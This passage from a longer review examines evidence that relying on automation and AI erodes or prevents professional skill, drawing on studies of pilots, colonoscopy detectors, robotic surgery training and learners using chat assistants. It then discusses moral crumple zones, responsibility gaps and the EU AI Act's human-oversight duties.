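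These averages don't show how quickly an experienced professional would lose a skill. Most of the people in the experiments had only just learned the task, whereas a physician has practised for years beyond basic competence, which earlier reviews identified as a strong protection against forgetting. She also usually loses only part of her practice, because she still sees patients and diagnoses some of them without help.

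### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots are in a similar position because they keep working while a machine does part of the job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 volunteer Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged 17,844 flight hours. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing in a NASA simulator with different amounts of automation. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

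The pilots' control of the aircraft had held up well. Without either aid, they kept to 47 of the 48 courses assigned during the arrival. They missed 15 per cent of assigned speeds, compared with 8 per cent on autopilot, but the difference could be due to chance.

The 16 pilots did worse when Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and follows the aircraft's progress along it. Nearly all could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a beacon. But four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the lowest permitted height, and six did not fly the correct heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot got through the exercise without an error of this kind. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

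The experimenters also secretly disabled the warning system and made some instruments fail. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but many did not follow it up. When one altimeter lagged, the five pilots who did not check the others all strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, a fault much like the one on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times.

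This agrees with the finding that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones, but it does not prove that these pilots had lost any skill. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group who had flown with less automation, so some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing strange readings. Those who said they practised such problems in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest.

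Inattention may also have played a part. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots habitually let their minds wander while the automation flies, and so lose the practice they would get from following what it does. But they measured mind-wandering and errors in the same session, so distraction that day could also explain the correlations.

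Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or the time since flight school did. These results are consistent with those from the 747 pilots, because hand skills can become less exact long before they fail. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed from the ideal path.

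*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. Seven captains and two first officers flew outside the limits allowed in the licensing test. The captains had over four times as many flying hours, but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous month, against 16.6 for the first officers. The captains were also twenty years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. The 2016 study included captains and first officers from both fleets, which reduces the confounding from age and rank.

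Pilots on long flights would get little landing practice even without an autopilot, so these comparisons are better evidence about lack of practice than about automation. Haslbeck and colleagues also describe a more direct test of automation, a 1995 experiment by Veillette in which pilots accustomed to automated aircraft strayed further from the ideal path when they flew by hand.

Pilots may not realise that they are out of practice. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot. Haslbeck and colleagues report that pilots in Gillen's research rated their own skills higher than their flying justified.

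### Accountants who lost their software

An office can go for years without noticing that its staff have lost a skill. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied an IT service firm that discontinued a program that handled the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. The program contained no AI, and the accountants had used it for more than a decade. Once it was gone, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*. This disrupted their daily work and the firm's processes. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call such a loss "latent" because it may not be obvious while the program is running.

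The same researchers later explained in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) how the loss could build up. As people rely more on a program, they and their organisation become complacent. Staff become less aware of what the program is doing, do less to maintain their own competence, and assess its output less carefully. They therefore get less practice at the thinking behind the task, and their skill erodes. An accountant who has forgotten how to spread a machine's cost over its working life will find it harder to recognise a wrong figure and has more reason to trust the program. Workers and managers may both fail to notice this.

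*What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought the program was highly beneficial and believed that complacency had left his team unprepared. Both could be true, since a decade of saved work may outweigh the trouble of one recovery.

The case is good evidence that a working system can hide a loss of skill, but it covers only one firm, so it cannot show how often this happens. Nobody had tested the accountants before they began to rely on the program. Over more than ten years, a firm may also hire people who never learned to do the work by hand, and their difficulties would look much like forgetting.

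### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The closest modern test comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel. While withdrawing the camera, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems for colonoscopy are image detectors rather than language models, and they mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

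Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the endoscopist had the detector's help. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

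In a review of the study, Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the patients in the two periods may have differed. By Zhou's figures, the share of women dropped from 62 to 55 per cent, but men have more adenomas, so this should have raised the detection rate, not lowered it. After adjustment for such factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower in the later period, a slightly larger fall than in the raw figures. The patients may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The study did not report how long endoscopists took to withdraw the camera, and they can miss adenomas if they hurry. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

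Even if the fall was real, skill decay is a doubtful explanation. Three months is a short time for people with this much experience to forget what an adenoma looks like, especially as they kept examining some patients without AI. Lenharo quotes the researchers' suggestion that clinicians become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without the tool. Reduced effort could lower detection immediately. Zhou mentions another possibility, that endoscopists who get used to waiting for the detector's marks search less actively on days without it. This is based on an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when a detector was on.

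Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline over three years at a single centre. The hospital put detectors in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without them. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it. Endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand maintained a higher detection rate without AI, and the weaker ones showed no significant change.

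Three years is long enough for a slow loss of skill to appear, but also for endoscopists to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide the loss. The two groups of patients also differed, with 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the other. *Reply to Henry and East* attributes this difference mainly to unmeasured confounding factors. It also acknowledges that the endoscopists worked in rooms with and without AI throughout, so the regular work without AI may have kept them in practice.

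In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after the use of AI. Mori was also one of Budzyń's co-authors. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more, because the national registry records these without waiting for a laboratory result.

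| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

Only the less experienced group improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first period and the last, so Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the endoscopists had neither gained nor lost skill.

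The apparent lasting gain in the less experienced group's final figure mostly reflects who did the examinations. Four of the seven endoscopists did 420 of the 476 examinations in the last period, and those four had averaged 37.5 per cent before they used AI. When the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). This comparison did not adjust for differences between patients. In the last period, the group saw older patients, who tend to have more polyps, and fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom the endoscopists found polyps less often. Both changes could have hidden a small loss of skill.

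For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3 to roughly 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the six did worse after the AI was removed, and three did better. As a group they had found no more polyps with the detector than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

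| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About six months | Three years | About three and a half years |
| Endoscopists | 19, all highly experienced | Stronger and weaker detectors, no novices | 13, from fairly new to highly experienced |
| When they worked without AI | On some days, while using it on others | In some rooms, while using it in others | After the clinics removed it |
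| Detection without AI | Fell by 6.0 points | Did not decline | No significant change |
| What could mislead | Different patients, unknown withdrawal times | Improvement over time, unmeasured differences between patients | Different patients, few examinations by some endoscopists |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may reduce unaided detection only while endoscopists are still using it at other times. This would reconcile their result with Budzyń's, though Okumura's endoscopists also used AI alongside unaided work and showed no decline. An effect that disappears once the AI is removed looks more like lower effort or a changed way of searching than lost skill. Skill may also have been lost and quickly relearned, because each endoscopist aimed to perform at least 100 examinations in the last period, and the average could hide a poor first few weeks.

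Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, their reply to several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). They also pointed out that if doctors in a trial do worse without AI because they have been using it, comparing their assisted and unassisted work will exaggerate the benefit of the AI.

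### Missing evidence on language models

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows experienced professionals through months of work with a language model and then tests them without it. Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and based the review's main findings on nine studies, of which only Budzyń's was about retained skill. Sánchez did not try to find every study, so such a study may exist, but Gan and Gan do not mention one either in their September 2026 account of the evidence.

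In an American survey that Lenharo cites, 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Evidence from a customer-support company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied points the other way, since agents still did better during outages of their AI tool than before they had it. But the agents who gained most from the tool were beginners, who still had much to learn and few skills to lose.

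The colonoscopy results are a poor guide to how a language model would affect a physician's skills. A detector takes over part of one visual search, while the endoscopist still handles the camera and looks at the same picture. A language model can take the history, summarise the record and propose the diagnosis, so a physician could lose practice in all three. She could also keep much of her practice by challenging each draft. How much skill she loses probably depends on whether she challenges the drafts or simply accepts them, so a study would have to record this.

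### When losing a skill is acceptable

People often give up skills for good reasons. Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, argues that workers must give up obsolete skills to benefit from new technology. Van de Sande and colleagues call the process "skill reallocation" and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilots. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame as closely can put more effort into exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about a growth.

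Gan and Gan's mathematical model gives this argument some support. It describes an organisation that checks its work with both an automated checker and human reviewers, and decides how much practice to pay for. In one illustration, an organisation with a very good checker catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works. Because it pays for no routine practice, it catches only 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails. An organisation with a weaker checker keeps its reviewers in practice and catches 86.8 and 75.0 per cent respectively. Suppose these rates stay fixed and the checker is out of action for a share f of the time. The organisation with the better checker then catches more errors overall if

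99.3(1 − f) + 21.5f > 86.8(1 − f) + 75.0f

which is true whenever f is below about 0.19. Few companies would keep a checker that was out of action for a fifth of the time, so on this calculation it usually pays to let the skill go.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. An organisation may care much more about errors during a failure, for example if a hospital's software goes down during a major emergency. Unless the work can wait until the software returns, the organisation needs people who can do it immediately, so retraining staff after the failure would be too late. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The existing staff lose skill three times before the training helps, so they need to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37 times the minimum skill.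 Regulators require airline pilots and reactor operators to have practised recently, partly because their work cannot wait.

The calculation also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. Van de Sande and colleagues say skill reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions do not preserve the abilities people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". Staff can see when a tool is absent, but detecting a misleading one requires an independent check or somebody skilled enough to notice the error.

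Penttinen adds that losing expertise causes trouble when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough. A shop assistant can safely forget long division, because calculators are almost never wrong, another is always within reach, and nobody asks the assistant to certify the answers. A physician could also safely forget how to calculate a drug dose if the pharmacy checked every dose by a separate method. But she cannot safely forget how to diagnose the patients whose drafts she signs, because the hospital relies on her to recognise when a draft is wrong.

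## How beginners can fail to acquire the skill that checking requires

A physician who qualifies after her hospital has adopted the model may never have developed diagnostic skill. Her older colleagues spent years making diagnoses under supervision, and they draw on that experience when they check the model's drafts. If she has seen a draft before almost every diagnosis, she has much less experience to draw on. Some researchers call this never-skilling, a term that The Next Web's *Never-skilling* contrasts with the deskilling of experts who stop practising.

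Professions usually start beginners on routine cases. A junior doctor who has worked through a few hundred ordinary chest infections is better placed to notice the one that is something else. But a model also tends to handle routine cases best, so these are the cases a hospital has most reason to hand over. Doctors are then left to find the model's occasional wrong draft, which takes the expertise that routine work used to build. Bainbridge raised the same worry about later generations of plant operators.

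The effects appear slowly. If physicians work for 30 years and retire at a steady rate, two-thirds of those checking the model's drafts will have trained without it 10 years after the hospital adopts it, and one-third after 20 years. The hospital's early results therefore depend mostly on skills that new physicians may not be acquiring.

### Surgical trainees and the robot

Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, watched trainees lose practice in this way. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he spent two years observing surgery at five sites and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. He compared traditional open surgery with surgery using the da Vinci, a four-armed robot that a surgeon controls from a console about 15 feet from the patient.

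In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands in the patient for most of the work. Residents, the doctors training to be surgeons, therefore took part from the start and did more as they improved. A surgical robot lets one surgeon do nearly everything. Beane explained in The Conversation that residents either cleared smoke and fluid at the bedside or sat at a second console, waiting for a turn. When they got one, the surgeon often interrupted or took back control in front of everyone. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident who would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure. Beane told UC Santa Barbara's news service that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice". Green, Abrahamson and colleagues also observe that the robot separates trainer from trainee and makes the surgeon less dependent on help.

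A minority of residents learned anyway, through what Beane calls shadow learning. Some specialised in robotic surgery as early as medical school, and their general training suffered. Others rehearsed on simulators and studied recorded operations on YouTube. Many operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Urology residents, for instance, moved to departments where the senior surgeons knew the robot less well, so they were more willing to let residents operate but less able to notice their mistakes. Residents who could already operate well got more time at the console, which left less for everyone else.

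The residents who had not learned robotic surgery still qualified to perform it. One senior surgeon said graduates of top programmes had only watched it, and "watching a movie doesn't make you an actor". In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the hospitals gave these surgeons causal power without making sure they had the knowledge to use it.

In a laboratory study, the experimenter decides how much practice people get. Beane's fieldwork followed real surgical training and shows how practice disappears without anyone intending it. The senior surgeons knew that residents needed time at the console, but also that a resident would be slower and make more mistakes on a real patient. Neither the usual teaching methods nor the final qualification corrected the problem. Porterfield, Podolsky and colleagues wrote in *Structured Resident Training in Robotic Surgery* (2026) that surgeons had still not agreed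 on a universal training pathway.

Observation and interviews cannot show how much worse these residents operated than earlier ones. The da Vinci is also a weak example of automation, since a person still controls every cut. Residents lost practice because the expert no longer needed an assistant. Junior lawyers could lose practice just as easily if a partner got first drafts from a language model instead of from them.

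Beane cites a closer parallel from Callen Anthony's study of an investment bank. Junior analysts there collected reports from software and passed them to senior partners, who interpreted them without the juniors. One group ignored this division and did the analysis together. The work took longer and contained more mistakes, but the juniors learned how to value a company. They also discovered that different software packages' valuations of the same company sometimes differed by billions of dollars, which a junior who only passed the reports along would have had little chance of noticing.

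### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people still learn when they do the work themselves with a model's help. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. All the participants then took a quiz without AI.

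According to Anthropic, where the research took place, programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 per cent. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the effect is substantial (a standardised difference of 0.74) and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could easily be due to chance, though four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second program.

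The quiz covered concepts, reading code and debugging (finding and diagnosing errors). Shen and Tamkin left out writing code so that syntax errors would not distort the scores, and Anthropic considers the other three skills the most important for overseeing code that a model has written. The gap between people with and without the assistant was widest in debugging. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that people without the assistant learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors, a median of three against one, and had to work out the causes themselves. Fixing some of these errors, such as starting an operation without telling the program to wait for it, required understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown by question type, so it is less reliable than the overall result.

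They also watched the screen recordings and grouped the assistant's users by how they had worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
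| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the people without an assistant. This is weak evidence that the assistant does no harm to people who ask it good questions, because the groups are tiny and the programmers chose how to use it. Those who understood Trio quickly may have been the ones who preferred questions about concepts. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it, which suggests that thinking mattered more than time spent at the keyboard.

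Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but over half had been coding for at least seven years. The trial therefore shows that even experienced programmers can finish a job in a new library without learning the library. It is weaker evidence about people who have never learned to program. The participants were also paid a flat fee and told to be quick, and they had no particular reason to use Trio again. A developer who expected to maintain the code might have asked more questions. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with a coding agent, which requires far less from its user than a chat assistant does.

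In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25 per cent did so despite an explicit warning. An employer who asks beginners to practise unaided could easily have the same problem.

### Practising with the answers at hand

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied people who were still learning the basics in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

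Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had an open, ChatGPT-like chatbot based on GPT-4. A third set had a guided tutor built on the same model and instructed to give hints, ask pupils to show their work and never reveal the full solution. The tutor also had the correct answer and a list of common mistakes, which teachers had written for each problem.

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the guided tutor by 127 per cent. In the exam, pupils who had used the open chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, with an average of about 27 points out of 100 compared with about 32. Pupils who had used the guided tutor did about as well as those without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

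The open chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time when asked for the answer, so it might have taught pupils faulty methods. Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing its errors on each practice problem with pupils' results on the matching exam problem. The chatbot's faulty reasoning lowered practice scores but had no clear further effect in the exam. The researchers concluded that pupils had mostly copied its answers without following the reasoning. The pupils' messages support this, since the most common was "What is the answer?" Pupils who had used the open chatbot did not think they had learned less. Those who had used the guided tutor thought they had done better in the exam, but they had not.

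A more accurate chatbot would not necessarily solve the problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 adults. One group worked through a series of problems with a GPT-5-based assistant that already had the correct solution to each one, and another group worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

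| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, which left a stronger comparison group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. Both differences were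 statistically significant in the reading experiment.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints. The groups had not differed significantly in the test beforehand, which supports the use of hints, but differences between the people who chose each approach may still explain part of the gap. The 37 people who said they had not used the assistant solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for people who never had one. Both groups had practised without AI, so much of that difference probably comes from the kind of person who declines help.

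Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence. They suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to feel that unaided work takes too long, and miss the chance to find out what they can do. But ten minutes with a chatbot is a short time to change how persistent someone is, and some participants may simply have been annoyed to lose it. People who had used the chatbot had also practised less, so their lower scores could reflect less learning, less effort or both.

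### When practice with AI taught people something

In other trials, people kept what they had gained, as the customer-support agents apparently did when their AI tool went down. In *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people practised writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. According to an account on ZNetwork, those who had practised with the tool later wrote better letters unaided, and just studying an example that the AI had revised helped about as much. Lay forecasters had expected the tool to impair learning.

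*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of experiments, describes a trial by Hou and colleagues in which 95 undergraduates revised material on construction engineering. Students who followed a structured method for questioning the AI scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than students who had only lecture slides. Those who used the AI as they liked scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher.

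Learners could finish the exercise by copying in the arrangements that did harm. The guided tutor in Turkey made copying difficult, and the structured questions gave Hou's students something to do with the AI besides asking for answers. Only the Turkish trial and Hou's randomly assigned people to different ways of using AI, so they are much better evidence on design than the patterns Shen and Tamkin or Liu and colleagues observed. The Turkish tutor combined hints with correct solutions, and its results alone cannot separate their effects. But the assistant in Liu and colleagues' experiments also had correct solutions and still did harm, which suggests that the hints mattered more.

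Complete answers can also teach, as the cover letters show. A reader can see most of what makes a good letter good and imitate it. But one of the Turkish problems asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, and the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, doesn't show how to solve the next problem. A draft diagnosis with a paragraph of reasons falls between the two. A trainee can learn from the reasons if she compares them with her own, but she can also sign the diagnosis without reading them.

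### From an hour's practice to a career

Shen and Tamkin, Bastani and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of practice, and results can change later. In another trial in the same review, 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17 completed ten sessions with or without an AI coding tool. The two groups scored almost the same on an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later, the group that had used AI was somewhat better at modifying code, though the difference was only marginally significant. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, studied undergraduates who had attempted problems with an AI's help before being taught the material, and followed them for seven weeks afterwards. Whether the early gains lasted depended on how the students practised afterwards.

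Longer records exist, but the causes of the changes in them are harder to identify. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that since generative AI became available, students working unsupervised have taken less time to finish the kinds of mathematics problem that AI can easily solve. They also retained less when later tested under supervision. Students did not get faster under supervision, which points to AI, although the researchers inferred its use from the students' behaviour. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a change in how newer cohorts practise, but acknowledges that its data do not establish AI as the cause.

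A career also gives beginners time to make up for learning less from each case. If a tool lets a trainee handle 15 per cent more cases, the average gain in the customer-support study, she learns as much overall if each case teaches her at least 87 per cent of what it used to (1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.87). In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the assistant saved little time and lowered quiz scores by about a quarter, so extra cases would not have made up the loss. Beginners in a real job also have colleagues who correct them, and they remember the consequences of their work. But Beane's residents had years of training and expert teachers, and most of them still did not learn to use the robot well.

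The experiments show that finishing a task with a model's help is poor evidence of having learned to do it, and that learners often cannot tell the difference. They do not show how much worse a physician would be after five years of training with drafts, and they did not test the skill that matters most here, which is checking an AI's work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews much of this research and concludes that none of it can replace a delayed test of that skill.

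Perhaps beginners could learn to check without first learning to do the task. A hospital could give trainees drafts with known errors and grade them on what they find. Shen and Tamkin's debugging results lend this some support, because they suggest that people learn to diagnose errors by dealing with them, and a model's mistakes might serve as well as a trainee's own. But trainees would still need some idea of the right diagnosis to see that a draft was wrong. If they can get that only by working through whole cases, the hospital will have to keep giving them cases without the model, including many the model would have got right.

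## Who is held responsible when the person in charge had little control

A physician who never learned to diagnose without the model still signs its drafts, and the hospital records her as the person who decided. If a draft is wrong and the patient dies, his family, the hospital's lawyers and perhaps a court will look first to her because she signed it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisations behind it, at the operator's expense.

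### How blame reached the operators at Three Mile Island

Elish's cases include Air France 447 and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, both as designed. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

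A light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but when it went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the cooling system, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, following their training, and part of the reactor core melted.

People blame the operators in such a case because they usually start looking for a cause at the last human action that could have changed the outcome, which here was the decision to cut back the water. They now know that the valve was open, so they can see that the decision was wrong. They then settle on "operator error" as the explanation and on retraining or dismissing the operators as the remedy, and see no need to ask why the decision seemed sensible at the time.

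During the accident at Three Mile Island, more than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and the computer that printed them fell far behind. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors asked for clearer instructions, but these never reached Three Mile Island.

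These facts are public because President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident. The commission concluded that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but it traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures, the design of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. So blame does not always stay with the operator. Elish chose famous accidents, which illustrate how operators come to be blamed but not how often it happens.

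After a wrong diagnosis in an emergency department, a local review would probably look at the patient's record, which contains the draft, the signature and the time of each. The four-minute schedule, the number of physicians on the shift and the rule that the physician must explain every rejected draft are in other people's files. She may deserve some blame, for instance if she had time to open the scan and did not, but if she is also blamed for the schedule, she is in a moral crumple zone.

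### When nobody can fairly be blamed

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the responsibility gap. Neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns can fully predict what it will do. If people are responsible only for what they could foresee and control, there may be nobody to hold responsible for the harm it does. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He concluded that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for some of what the weapons do, and that blaming the weapon itself would be pointless.

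In a moral crumple zone, people blame the wrong person or blame one person too much, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody deserves the blame. If the hospital's managers knew that the model often missed a disease and still allowed four minutes per patient, they are at fault, and blaming only the physician puts her in a crumple zone. If the model had passed every reasonable test, failed in a way nobody could have expected, and misled a physician who checked it carefully, there may be a gap. The two can also occur together, because people who want somebody to answer for a death may blame the operator even when nobody is at fault.

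Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that responsibility gaps do not exist. They say some harms are nobody's fault, like many accidents that involve no machine. For the rest, they blame the designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed a machine to be riskier than it should have been. This is convincing as a claim about who deserves blame, but those people can still be very hard to identify. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, distinguishes the providers of a model, the integrators who build prompts and interfaces around it, the deployers who put it into use, and the overseers. Providers and deployers also keep changing their parts of the system, so the version investigators examine may not be the one that made the mistake.

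### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act sets rules for human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. It places the duties on organisations, not on the individual overseer, whose liability depends mostly on other law, such as medical negligence law.

The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the amended official text, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

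- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation matters because the pairs in Skitka's experiment worked together and made no fewer errors than people working alone.

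The deployer, here the hospital, has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues require. Authority gives the overseer causal power, while training and an understandable system give her epistemic access. But neither article sets a minimum time for each decision, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A hospital could choose an experienced physician, train her well and still give her only four minutes for each decision. A court might then have to decide whether she had the "necessary support".

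The AI Act's rule on automation bias requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, not that they resist it. Skitka's students had been warned, and the physicians tested by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course, but both groups still followed a good deal of wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that authorities will struggle to enforce the awareness requirement. An inspector can confirm that a warning appears on the screen, but can hardly confirm that a tired physician has it in mind. The warning might later count against the physician as proof that she knew the danger.

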